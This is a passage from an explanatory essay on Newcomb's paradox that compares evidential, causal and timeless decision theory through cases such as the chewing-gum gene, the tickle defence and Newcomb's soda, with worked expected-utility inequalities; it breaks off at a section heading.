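The original question may have no answer, since the right choice varies so much with the explanation. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the question is "not properly posed". Benford, a physicist who used to discuss the paradox with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would just have taken the closed box because he saw no reason to "fight a God-like being".

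Wolpert and Benford imagine two players, Fearful and Realist, who are playing different games without realising it. Fearful thinks the predictor controls how well the forecast matches the choice, and that he himself controls only how likely he is to choose each option, so he should one-box. Realist thinks the predictor controls only how likely each forecast is, and that he himself can choose with whatever probabilities he likes, independently of the forecast, so he should two-box. Each maximises expected utility correctly in the game he believes he is playing.

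The two games cannot both be going on. To see why, suppose that a player one-boxes with probability q, and that the predictor is right with probability r whichever option he takes. After a forecast of one-boxing, the odds that he one-boxes are rq to (1 − r)(1 − q). After a forecast of two-boxing, they are (1 − r)q to r(1 − q). If his choice is independent of the forecast, as Realist assumes, these odds must be equal. Unless he is certain to choose one particular option, that requires

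r² = (1 − r)²,

so r = ½. A predictor who is at all better than a coin toss is therefore incompatible with Realist's assumption. Wolpert and Benford conclude that perfect accuracy is a red herring, since the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy.

They add that their mathematics doesn't require the forecast to come before the choice. Suppose the "predictor" works out afterwards what the player did. Fearful now worries that someone is watching him, while Realist believes he can hide his choice so completely that anyone else can only guess. In this version, Realist's assumption looks much less attractive.

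But Realist is not a typical causal decision theorist. According to Craig, David Lewis would recommend taking both boxes even to someone who knew that she would get only $1,000 by doing so. Lewis accepts that the choice and the contents are correlated and denies only that the choice affects the contents. Wolpert and Benford cannot represent his position because they use only two variables, the forecast and the choice, and a common cause would be a third. The probabilities also cannot settle the direction of causation, since anyone can calculate the same joint probabilities starting from either variable. If the standard statement of the problem leaves anything out, it leaves out causal information, which would tell a causal decision theorist which calculation to do.

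Isaac Levi complained of a different gap, which Craig describes. A good record could mean that most forecasts of each kind came true, or that most people who made each choice had been forecast correctly. The first can be true without the second. Suppose a predictor forecasts one-boxing for 990 players, of whom 900 do it, and two-boxing for 10, of whom 9 do it. At least 90% of each kind of forecast came true, yet 90 of the 99 people who took both boxes found the closed box full. For this predictor d is only about 0.09, so an EDT agent would take both boxes at Mackie's payoffs, though not at the standard ones. Craig replies that Nozick ruled this out by stating that earlier one-boxers all got the million and earlier two-boxers only $1,000.

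Simon Burgess argues that the right choice depends on a detail missing from the problem, whether the predictor has already gathered its information. Before it has, the chooser can still influence the forecast, so she should commit herself to one-boxing. Afterwards, she should take both boxes, but whether she gets the million depends on what she did earlier. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. In both cases you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it.

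Some of the *Scientific American* readers had also said that their choice would depend on whether the predictor waited until they had started thinking about the problem. This suggests committing early, which is good practical advice for someone who hears about the game in time, but the first stage may be over before she can use it. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who reads the player's DNA at birth, in which case a CDT agent would see no point in committing herself later. Even if she can commit in time, she has to make a commitment that she will actually keep, because if she knows that she will reconsider when she sees the boxes, a good predictor will know it too. *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* (Weber 2016) similarly makes the answer depend on the order of the moves, and the agent one-boxes if her subjective probability about that order is high enough.

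Nozick had already ruled out some of these explanations. He stipulated that the player's actual decision is not part of the explanation of the forecast, which excludes backward causation. Wolpert and Benford argue instead that he excluded it by requiring only that predictions be highly accurate, not certain. That reason is weaker, because a cause can be unreliable whether it acts forward or backward in time. In Nozick's story, nobody touches the box after the predictor fills it or leaves it empty, which excludes the trapdoor.

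With C set aside, an EDT agent one-boxes under both L and G, as long as she believes that the record applies to her. A causal decision theorist who is sure that she isn't a simulation two-boxes under L, G and N. The problem is therefore specified well enough for these two traditional theories, and their disagreement isn't a misunderstanding about which game is being played. The problem remains underspecified only for TDT. TDT's supporters also have to read Nozick's stipulation as covering only the physical event of deciding at the boxes, because they think the result of the player's reasoning helps explain the forecast.

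### Can the intended situation occur?

Mackie drew a stronger conclusion from his list, writing that the paradoxical situation, as intended, is "of a kind that simply cannot occur". The paradox arises only if the player's own reasoning decides what she does, her choice does not affect the contents, and the predictor is still reliable about her. Each explanation seems to break one of these conditions. The trapdoor and backward causation make her choice a cause of the contents. With hypnosis or infallible psychology, her own reasoning does not decide what she does. If the predictor was lucky or she can fool it, its record is no evidence about the present game.

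Others also rejected the problem. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent and 4 said that such a predictor could not exist, while 89 chose one box and 37 chose two. Maitzen and Wilson go further than Mackie and claim that a hidden regress makes every genuine version of the problem impossible to understand, whatever the predictor's method. Burgess wrote partly to defend the problem against them.

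Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, answers Mackie with a story set in a deterministic world that obeys classical physics. Beings far smaller than any known particle measure the particles in a person's body so precisely that they can predict her behaviour for the next 24 hours. A day before she chooses, they write a cheque too small for her to see, for either a million pounds or nothing, and put it in the second box. Schmidt thinks she would naturally feel that her choice influenced what they wrote. He calls this backward causation in a specific sense, while admitting that in other senses there is none. On an ordinary causal diagram, no arrow goes back in time. The story belongs in L because the state of her body causes both the forecast and, through her reasoning, the choice.

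Andy's case supports the same point with less physics, and it involves simulation, which is missing from Mackie's list. Andy thinks about the boxes and acts on his conclusion. His choice doesn't affect the contents, and the forecast is reliable because his copy went through the same thinking. One could object that Andy isn't free, since his choice was predictable. Nozick's comments to Gardner contain a reply: the causes of a belief or an action might "go through" reasons and work only to the extent that the reasons are good. Andy's deliberation can work this way, unlike a hypnotist's suggestion.

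The blogger thiagovscoelho gives a newer argument for Mackie's conclusion in *Against Newcomb* (2025). To face Newcomb's problem, the player must know that the forecast will match her act without first knowing what she will do. She could know this only from some mechanism linking the two. If the mechanism works regardless of her deliberation, she has no decision to make, and if her deliberation can still go either way, she can't know that the forecast will match.

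The second half of this dilemma doesn't follow. Someone who has inspected two calculators knows that they will show the same product before she knows what that product is. Andy can likewise know that his copy's choice will match his own while he is still working out what to choose. But he can't reach a conclusion that his copy did not reach.

At Mackie's payoffs, EDT and CDT disagree about any predictor who is more than 55% accurate and whose success the choice doesn't cause, so the conflict doesn't require anything as powerful as Schmidt's tiny observers or an exact copy. A fairly good psychologist might be enough with ordinary people. It is less clear whether she would be enough with a player who already knows everything the psychologist has noticed about the player's inclinations, because the choice might then give the player no further evidence about the forecast.

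## What happens when a hidden common cause explains the correlation?

EDT and TDT differ most clearly in G, the group of explanations in which a common cause bypasses the chooser's reasoning. Philosophers usually discuss these cases with medical examples. Yudkowsky's example, about chewing gum, starts with a correlation that is explained only later.

### The chewing-gum problem

Suppose researchers find that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. They wonder whether saliva sliding down the throat wears away the throat's defences against bacteria. If so, gum causes the abscesses, and chewing it is the wrong choice under all three theories.

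Then a second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and gives separate death rates for people with and without it:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewers do better in both rows. The researchers also find that, in a test tube, saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria that cause the abscesses. Their new explanation is that CGTA makes people prone to abscesses and also more likely to chew gum, which protects them a little. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a correlation reverses once the population is divided into groups.

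The figures from the two studies don't quite fit together. Whatever share of chewers carry the gene, their overall death rate must lie between 8% and 89%, so it can't be 90%. Similarly, the rate for non-chewers can't be below 11%. To calculate what each theory advises, we therefore have to choose our own gene frequencies. Suppose half the population carries CGTA, and that 90% of carriers chew gum but only 10% of other people do. Then 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, so

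P(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

P(death | don't chew) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198.

A naive EDT agent, who takes no account of what she knows about her own inclinations, compares these two numbers and avoids gum. A TDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene gives it a probability of ½ whichever option she considers, because her decision has no effect on her genes. She calculates

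P(death | do D = chew) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

P(death | do D = don't chew) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55,

and chews. CDT gives the same answer by the same sums. If a thousand people with this mix of genes all followed naive EDT, about 550 of them would die of abscesses, compared with 485 if they all chewed.

The TDT agent chews gum regardless of the frequencies we chose, because chewing lowers her risk of death by 0.03 + 0.07p, where p is her probability of having the gene. This reduction is always between 3 and 10 percentage points. The naive EDT agent's choice depends on the frequencies, but even a weak correlation is enough to make her avoid gum. If a share q of chewers and 1 − q of non-chewers carry the gene, she avoids gum whenever q is above about 0.538.

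*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes the best-known version of this problem, in which a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and people find it hard to reason from a premise they know to be false.

### Why a TDT agent chews

Two-boxers have long used cases like this against one-boxers. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked anyone who disagreed to say what makes the dominance argument right in the medical case and wrong in Newcomb's. Yudkowsky begins his answer by considering what a person would want to commit to in advance. Even a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing if she could do so before the forecast. But she has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because she has had her genes from birth.

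Yudkowsky also asks how the correlation between gum and the gene could last. If people reasoned as CDT recommends, everyone would start chewing once the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. To preserve the correlation, he imagines that people without CGTA are naive EDT agents, who avoid gum, and that the gene turns its carriers into a different kind of decision-maker, who chews. Louie is a carrier, though he may not know it.

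The gene now affects Louie's reasoning by determining which computation he runs, but it doesn't determine that computation's answer, and the answer doesn't determine who has the gene. If the computation's answer were to avoid gum, all the other carriers would avoid it too. Avoiding gum would then no longer be evidence about anyone's genes, and 99% of carriers would die instead of 89%, so Louie chews. If he wishes he had avoided gum because he would then probably lack the gene, he is imagining his own answer changing while everyone else who runs the same computation still answers "chew". Yudkowsky thinks Bob, the causal decision theorist, makes the same mistake when he imagines choosing differently from the predictor's simulation of him.

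Yudkowsky adds that a naive EDT agent could test her own prediction. If she doesn't carry the gene and chews gum for a few months, she will get abscesses at the low rate of a gene-free chewer, instead of the high rate she expected. She could reply that most people don't chew gum to test a decision theory, so the statistics for ordinary chewers don't apply to her experiment. That seems right, but then her reason for chewing affects what her chewing is evidence of, and she may be able to chew without giving up EDT.

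### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this idea in the 1980s. His argument, known as the tickle defence, has three premises:

1. The gene can make a rational person chew gum only by giving her beliefs and desires, such as a craving, that make chewing look like the best thing to do.
2. By the time she decides, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
3. Once we take those beliefs and desires into account, people with the gene are no more likely to chew than people without it.

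Independence works in both directions, so the third premise implies that her chewing tells her nothing more about whether she has the gene. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes this step in symbols. If T is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C is the gene and A is the act, then

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C), so P(C | A & T) = P(C | not-A & T).

Suppose that a craving for gum raises an EDT agent's probability of having the gene to 90%. She knows about the craving before she decides, so chewing doesn't change that probability. Her risk of death is 80.9% if she chews and 90.2% if she doesn't. If she feels no craving and gives the gene a probability of 10%, the figures are 16.1% and 19.8%. Either way she should chew, and EDT now agrees with CDT and TDT.

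The first premise rules out a gene that changes how people decide. Khan quotes Eells's assumption that the causes of a person's rationality, such as her training, will overwhelm any such influence. Louie's gene violates this assumption because it changes its carriers' decision rule. *Did EDT get it right all along?* considers whether such a gene would alter a person's decision theory, her utility function or her information, and concludes that the utility function is the most plausible candidate in the smoking case. If so, once she observes what she wants, her act gives her no further evidence about whether she has the gene.

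The blogger pallas objects in *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* that the tickle defence changes the problem. In the original, the gene makes people choose gum, but in Eells's version it gives them an urge to choose it. Pallas is right about how people usually state the problem, although a gene has to affect choices somehow, and a craving is the obvious way.

### Reconsidering a tentative decision

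Some people might not be able to detect the craving, but Eells answered that they can still notice which way they are about to decide. An agent can make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about her genes, and ask again what she should do, repeating this until her answer stops changing. Suppose the tentative decision gives her all the evidence that the act itself would give. If she tentatively decides to avoid gum, the probability that she has the gene falls to 10%, but chewing is now better, so she switches. A tentative decision to chew raises the probability to 90%, but chewing is still better, so she stays with it.

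Yudkowsky complains that this procedure makes the agent assign probabilities to her own decisions and sometimes revise them sharply, and that it may never end. He also notes that Eells thought it led to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. An agent who leans towards one-boxing thinks the closed box is probably full, so she values it at $900,000 and both boxes at $901,000. She therefore starts to lean towards two-boxing, and now thinks the closed box is probably empty. Both boxes are still worth more to her, at $101,000 against $100,000, so she takes both.

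Most decision theorists at the time thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted this result in the defence's favour. But it is awkward for anyone whose reason for accepting EDT is that it recommends one-boxing. Yudkowsky would like a version of the defence that lets an EDT agent chew gum and still take one box, but says the agent would need a reason to use the defence in the gum case and not in Newcomb's problem.

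An EDT agent may be able to chew gum and one-box without changing her rule, because a tentative decision doesn't always contain all the evidence. If the gene affects only her first inclination, her second thoughts are no further evidence about her genes. But a predictor who runs a copy of her also runs her second thoughts. If she leans towards one box and then takes both, her copy did the same and the opaque box is empty. Her final act is therefore evidence about the box even once she knows her first inclination. This requires her to know that the predictor follows her reasoning to the end, though, and an unexplained predictor might have detected only her first inclination.

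### Does deliberation lead EDT to two-boxing?

Eells's procedure moves in discrete steps. Brian Skyrms instead modelled deliberation as a continuous process and found that it doesn't always lead an EDT agent to two-box. Huttegger (2023) explains this result and proposes a different model in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

Let x be the agent's current probability that she will take both boxes. In Skyrms's model, x rises when two-boxing has the higher expected utility and falls when one-boxing does. As before, she prefers one-boxing whenever d, the gap between the two conditional probabilities of a full box, is above 0.001. Skyrms represents her growing self-knowledge by letting d shrink to zero as she becomes certain which act she will choose.

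For illustration, suppose d = 3.2x(1 − x). Then d is 0.8 when she is completely undecided, which matches a 90% accurate predictor, so she starts to move towards one-boxing. As she becomes more certain that she will one-box, d shrinks, and when x reaches about 0.0003, d is only 0.001 and the two acts are worth the same. If she became any more certain, two-boxing would look better and she would move back towards it. So she remains almost sure that she will one-box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who was nearly certain to two-box from the start ends up fully committed to it.

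Eells replied that people often need to act and so can't stay undecided. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT that isn't part of the agent's preferences, which makes it a new theory. He instead questions why the agent should stop deliberating just because the two acts look equally good. If she believes that her act is still evidence about the box, she may have more to learn about herself. In his model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other during deliberation, however certain she is of what she will do. She may start by leaning towards one box, but once their difference, d, falls below 0.001, she changes course and ends up taking both.

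This removes the obstacle that Skyrms found, but Huttegger assumes that deliberation makes d shrink. His model shows what an EDT agent will do if she can eliminate the correlation by deliberating, but not whether she can.

Khan finds that the method doesn't work as well for another problem, called Death in Damascus. Death tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he is good at predicting where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and fleeing costs 1. Let a be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo if she stays, and b the probability that he will be there if she flees. Then

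EU(stay) = 10a

EU(flee) = 9(1 − b) − b = 9 − 10b,

and the two are equal when a + b = 0.9. In Huttegger's three-dimensional diagram of deliberation, the points where this holds form what Khan calls the "plane of indifference".

Suppose reflection moves a and b towards each other at the same rate. Their sum then stays constant, so Tereza can never cross the plane. If Death is 99% reliable, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. Their sum is 1, which is on the side of the plane where she prefers Damascus, so she stays there. But under a sophisticated form of CDT, she should randomise and flee with probability 0.474. For Huttegger's method to give the same result, a and b would have to approach each other at unequal rates, and Tereza's probability of fleeing would have to be exactly 0.474 when her act stops being evidence.

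The plane also shows why such details don't matter in Newcomb's problem. The two acts are equally good there wherever d = 0.001, so an agent who reaches d = 0 must end up two-boxing, whatever route she takes. In the gum case, she must likewise end up chewing, since chewing is always better once it tells her nothing about her genes.

### How much self-knowledge is enough?

In a reply to Eells that Huttegger quotes, David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also help partly rational people, who may not know how strong their desires are or may be influenced by something else.

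The tickle defence leads an EDT agent to chew gum even if her self-knowledge is fairly poor, but because the payoffs differ, it leads her to two-box in Newcomb's problem only if her self-knowledge is almost perfect. Suppose that after examining her inclinations, she gives the gene a probability of about ½, but her act would still be some evidence either way. By the earlier calculation, she will avoid gum only if the gene is at least about 8 percentage points more likely given that she chews than given that she doesn't, so she will chew if introspection removes most of the correlation. In Newcomb's problem, she will one-box unless d falls below 0.001. With a 90% accurate predictor, introspection would have to reduce d from 0.8 to less than an eight-hundredth of that value.

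Huttegger replies to Lewis that every theory of rational choice idealises. CDT, for example, requires people to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be too hard for them. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory. He also repeats Robert Stalnaker's point that people can have unconscious beliefs about their own unconscious beliefs, so they may know more about themselves than they can put into words.

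But Huttegger accepts that deliberation may fail to remove the correlation if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. She then thinks that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the rule she accepts is influencing her choice, and he says such an agent lacks "integrity". An EDT agent in this position may still one-box. Someone facing an unexplained predictor can't rule out that she is in this position, because a thousand correct predictions are what she would expect from a predictor who knew her better than she knew herself. *Did EDT get it right all along?* draws the evidentialist conclusion that as long as she doesn't know her inclination and her act is still evidence, she should use that evidence.

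### Newcomb's soda

Yudkowsky designed another case, Newcomb's soda, in which the agent can't detect the inclination. In a double-blind trial, an algorithm assigns half the participants chocolate soda and half vanilla soda. Each soda creates an unconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavor. Participants then choose chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda gets a million dollars, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets a thousand. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

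The expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. Under EDT, choosing chocolate ice cream has an expected value of $900,000 and choosing vanilla has one of $101,000. CDT and TDT recommend vanilla because the choice doesn't affect which soda the participant drank, and vanilla pays $1,000 more either way. She can't use the simple tickle defence, since by stipulation she doesn't know which desire she has.

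An EDT agent would want to bind herself to vanilla before drinking the soda. At that point her decision is not evidence about which soda she will get, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. But once she has drunk it, she prefers chocolate. She might therefore pay to stop herself from making the choice that EDT will later recommend, even though her winnings depend only on her soda and her ice cream, not on when she decides. A CDT agent has the same trouble in Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent one-boxes and eats vanilla, and has no reason to bind herself in either case.

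Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three one-boxed and also chose vanilla, though one of them said chocolate first. Four friends are too few to show what most people would do, but neither EDT nor CDT recommends the pair of choices the three one-boxers made. Nozick's later proposal that people weigh causal and evidential considerations together doesn't explain their answers either. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in the two problems, so any fixed weighting that favours one box also favours chocolate.

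### The case for chocolate

In *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, pallas argues that anyone who one-boxes should also choose chocolate ice cream. Earlier events determine our choices, so choosing can't change the past, but each choice is compatible only with some pasts. One-boxing with a perfect predictor is compatible only with a past in which the predictor filled the box. If this is a good reason to one-box, pallas thinks, it is also a good reason to make choices that are correlated with having good genes or having drunk the right soda.

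To show this, pallas imagines a game with two buttons. People with one gene live to 100, while those with another die of cancer at 40 on average. A perfect predictor says that everyone who presses A has the first gene and everyone who presses B has the second. According to pallas, you should press A, and the amount you would pay to do so should fall only gradually as the predictor becomes less accurate.

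The same reasoning applies to the soda. For a correlation of 99.9999% instead of 90%, pallas calculates that someone who played a million times and always ate chocolate would win nearly a trillion dollars, compared with about a billion for someone who always ate vanilla. But the algorithm assigns the sodas evenly, so someone who always ate vanilla would still drink the chocolate soda about half the time and win around $501 billion, compared with around $500 billion for someone who always ate chocolate. Nobody can eat the same flavour in a million games and also match their soda almost every time, so pallas's totals can't describe a person with a fixed policy.

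One of pallas's readers similarly objected that if many participants followed a decision theory they already held before drinking, they would choose independently of the soda and the correlation would disappear. The statistics must therefore come mostly from people who choose in some other way. In reply, pallas said that the soda might affect which decision theory people find convincing. The reader answered that reasoning about it beforehand would then be useless, because the vanilla soda will make you favour vanilla anyway.

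The reader also suggested three ways the predictor in the button game could always be right. It might offer the game only to people whose way of deciding matches their genes. Pressing A would then show that you have the good gene, but it wouldn't cure anyone who has the bad one. It might control which button people press, so that carriers of the bad gene press B however hard they try not to. Or it might change people's genes to match their choices, which is the only case where the choice causes the longer life.

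Even so, pallas points out that an EDT agent needs to know what the people in the study knew. If they had never heard of the link between gum and the gene, their habits are weak evidence about someone who has heard of it and avoids gum for that reason, so the agent should chew. If they knew as much as she does and reasoned in the same way, pallas thinks their results apply to her and she should avoid gum. In the soda trial, pallas assumes that all the participants know the rules, and so recommends chocolate.

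This also shapes pallas's answer to the argument about committing in advance. If every participant had done so and the correlation had still appeared, then committing to vanilla would be evidence of getting the vanilla soda, and an EDT agent should commit to chocolate. But the algorithm assigns the sodas afterwards, regardless of anyone's commitments. The correlation could survive only if something other than the sodas' effect on desire linked the commitment to the soda, and that would be a different problem.

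Under TDT, learning what earlier participants knew doesn't settle the matter. Even if the other participants reason exactly as a TDT agent does, the output of their shared computation has no effect on which soda the algorithm gave her. If they all decided to eat chocolate, those who drank vanilla soda would still get no million. She therefore eats vanilla even if the correlation is almost perfect, and accepts that most people who do so leave without the million. When someone points out that the chocolate-eaters are richer, she has to reply that they were lucky with their soda. Two-boxers say much the same about one-boxers, so she needs to show that the two cases differ.

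### The genetic Newcomb problem

Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a harder case where a study shows that most people who two-box have a certain gene, which one-boxers lack. The predictor looks only at the player's DNA and doesn't simulate her. It puts a million dollars in the closed box if she lacks the gene and leaves the box empty if she has it.

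On an ordinary causal diagram, this looks the same as the gum case. The gene leads to the bad outcome and also makes people likely to take the extra thousand, as CGTA makes them likely to chew. CDT recommends two-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing unless the player has learned enough about her inclinations that her choice gives no further evidence about her DNA. Yet the story is so close to Newcomb's that someone who would chew gum may still want to take only one box.

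TDT's answer depends on how the gene is linked to two-boxing. Suppose the gene gives people an impulse to grab both boxes before they have thought about the problem. A player who is reasoning carefully can't affect whether she has the gene, so this is a case of G and she should two-box.

Suppose instead that the gene gives its carriers a particular way of reasoning, and that the predictor classes it as a two-boxing gene because this reasoning leads them to take both boxes. If the reasoning led to one-boxing, the predictor would have classed the gene differently and filled their boxes. A player with this gene runs the same computation, so its output determines both her choice and how the predictor treats people with her DNA. This is a case of L, and she should one-box. This couldn't happen with CGTA, because it damages people's throats whatever they decide about gum. A study that links a gene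 to two-boxing is consistent with both cases, and the player can't tell which one she is in just by learning that the predictor reads DNA.

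## What should one choose when the explanation is unknown?

A player who has no idea how the predictor works must consider all four groups of explanations. She can average over them, as Yudkowsky suggests for Andy. She should one-box if the probability that the contents depend on her reasoning is above a threshold determined by the payoffs.

### Two inequalities

Let c(C), c(L), c(G) and c(N) be the chooser's credences in the four groups, meaning the probabilities she gives them. They add up to 1. For each explanation e, let f₁(e) be the probability that the closed box is full if she sets D, the output of her decision process, to "one-box", and f₂(e) the probability if she sets it to "two-box". A TDT agent averages over the explanations:

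EU(one-boxing) = Σ c(e) · f₁(e) · M

EU(two-boxing) = Σ c(e) · f₂(e) · M + k.

Subtracting the second line from the first, we find that one-boxing is better when

Σ c(e) · [f₁(e) − f₂(e)] · M > k.

Under C, her reasoning produces her act and the act changes the contents, so f₁ − f₂ is d. It is also d under L, where the forecast varies with her reasoning. Under G and N nothing she decides makes any difference to the box, and f₁ − f₂ is 0. So TDT recommends one-boxing if

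[c(C) + c(L)] · d · M > k.

An EDT agent averages in the same way, but uses the probability of a full box conditional on each act. C and L again contribute d, and N contributes nothing. Under G her act is evidence about the common cause, though she may already have some of that evidence from knowing her own inclinations. Write s for the share of the correlation that survives this self-knowledge. (It no longer stands for the probability of being a copy.) EDT recommends one-boxing if

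[c(C) + c(L) + s · c(G)] · d · M > k.

These inequalities follow from the two rules in a few lines, though they are not a theorem from the literature. They differ only by the term s · c(G), which can't be negative. On these assumptions, the two theories disagree only when EDT one-boxes and TDT two-boxes.

A causal decision theorist who is sure she isn't a simulation counts only C, so her condition is c(C) · d · M > k.

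### A worked example

Suppose the chooser thinks a hidden common cause is the likeliest explanation. She gives 60% to G, 34.9% to N, 5% to L and 0.1% to C. The predictor is 99% accurate if a lasting link exists, so d is 0.98. The prize is $1,000,000, and she knows nothing about her own inclinations that would weaken the correlation, so s is 1. Then

TDT: (0.001 + 0.05) × 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $49,980

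EDT: (0.001 + 0.05 + 0.6) × 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $637,980.

These are the sums in the open box at which each theory switches from one box to two:

| Sum in the open box, k | TDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Below $49,980 | One box | One box |
| From $49,980 to $637,980 | Two boxes | One box |
| Above $637,980 | Two boxes | Two boxes |

With the standard $1,000 in the open box, both theories recommend one-boxing by a wide margin. The TDT agent takes one box even though she thinks it about 95% likely that the contents of the closed box don't depend on her decision. She will probably lose $1,000 by doing this, but a 5.1% chance that the million depends on her decision is worth far more.

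At the standard payoffs, the two theories can disagree only if the TDT agent's combined credence in C and L is below k/(dM), or about 0.102%. Someone who merely suspects a common cause should therefore one-box under either theory.

### Other credences

The switching points move in proportion to the credences. Here are the results for some other choosers, with d, s and M as before:

| What she mainly suspects | C | L | G | N | TDT switches at | EDT switches at |
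|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model of her reasoning | 0.1% | 60% | 5% | 34.9% | $588,980 | $637,980 |
| Luck | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 98.4% | $5,880 | $15,680 |
| A common cause, almost certainly | 0% | 0.05% | 99% | 0.95% | $490 | $970,690 |

In the top row, the chooser's credences in L and G are the reverse of those in the worked example. EDT's switching point stays the same, because when s is 1 it makes no difference to an EDT agent whether L or G is right. TDT's switching point rises almost twelvefold. In the bottom row, the standard $1,000 falls between the two switching points, so the chooser there takes one box if she follows EDT and both if she follows TDT.

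A chooser who is almost certain that the record was luck still one-boxes at the standard payoffs, because her 0.6% credence in C and L is nearly six times what TDT requires for one-boxing.

### How self-knowledge narrows the gap

The range of payoffs over which the theories disagree is s · c(G) · d · M wide, which comes to $588,000 in the worked example when s = 1. EDT's switching point falls to $343,980 if self-knowledge removes half of the correlation under G, and to $108,780 if it removes nine-tenths. At s = 0 it is $49,980, the same as TDT's, and the theories no longer disagree. The tickle defence is in effect an argument that s is close to 0 for a reflective agent.

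*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. One condition, which sets s at 1, is that nothing the player knows while deliberating, including which way she is leaning, changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. This can be stipulated in a thought experiment, but a person facing an actual predictor would have to work out how much her inclinations had already revealed.

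The inequalities also assume that self-knowledge does not change the correlation under L. This is reasonable if the predictor follows her reasoning to the end, but Eells thought that reflection would remove the correlation in Newcomb's problem too. If reflection removed all the correlation under both L and G, only C would still give an EDT agent a reason to one-box, and in the worked example her switching point would drop to $980. She would then take both boxes at the standard $1,000, while a TDT agent would keep one-boxing up to $49,980. So the rule that EDT one-boxes whenever TDT does depends on this assumption about L.

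### Unequal links and the value of money

Giving every group the same d simplifies the arithmetic. If d differs between groups, each group's credence has to be multiplied by that group's d. For example, if a predictor who models the chooser's reasoning would be right only 75% of the time, d under L is 0.5, and TDT's switching point in the worked example falls from $49,980 to $25,980. But after a thousand predictions without a mistake, such a weak link is hard to believe in any group.

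The assumption that utility is proportional to money has a larger effect. For most people a second million is worth less than the first, so a sure sum is worth more than a gamble with the same average. Suppose the chooser's utility is the square root of her winnings, and that under G and N she thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. TDT's switching point then drops to only about $8,400 in the open box, though she still one-boxes at the standard payoffs. Neal also assumes proportional utility, and calls it a convenience, since one can adjust the amounts of money until the differences in utility have the intended ratios.

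Finally, both inequalities use the same credences for both acts, on the assumption that choosing one box rather than two tells the chooser nothing about how the predictor works.

### Dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theorists had a way of handling this sort of doubt long before TDT. David Lewis's 1981 version uses what he called dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of whether and how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does now. Brian Skyrms developed a similar method in which the hypotheses describe whatever lies outside the agent's influence. In both versions, the agent works out how good each act would be under each hypothesis, then averages these values, weighted by how likely she thinks each hypothesis is.

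In Newcomb's problem there are four hypotheses to consider, and one-boxing compares with two-boxing as follows:

| Dependency hypothesis | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| The box is full whatever she does | −k |
| The box is empty whatever she does | −k |
| The box is full only if she one-boxes | M − k |
| The box is full only if she two-boxes | −M − k |

If q is an agent's credence in the third hypothesis minus her credence in the fourth, one-boxing is better when qM > k. If she is certain that she can't affect the contents, q = 0, so she two-boxes. If she suspects an imperfect trapdoor, q = c(C) · d, which gives the causal condition stated earlier.

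An EDT agent can use the same table, but she weights each hypothesis by its probability given that she performs the act. With a 99% accurate predictor and no causal influence, "full whatever she does" has a probability of 0.99 if she one-boxes and 0.01 if she two-boxes. Neal quotes Lewis as insisting that the calculation must instead use the unconditional credences in the hypotheses, because otherwise the agent would be counting an act as good merely for being a sign of good circumstances.

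TDT keeps Lewis's procedure but changes what counts as dependence. If the predictor has modelled the chooser's reasoning, Lewis would say the box is already full or empty, whatever she does. A TDT agent puts the same predictor in the third row, because she thinks the contents would have been different if her reasoning had produced a different output. Her inequality therefore includes c(L), which the causal one omits.

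The credences in all these calculations are the chooser's own, and they may be wrong. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often don't clearly distinguish what an agent believes from what is true. In Sjölander's definitions, an EDT or CDT agent maximises expected utility according to her own model of the world, however inaccurate it is. So a causal decision theorist who one-boxes because she wrongly suspects a trapdoor is still applying her decision theory correctly, despite her false belief about the boxes.

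### A little doubt about causal influence

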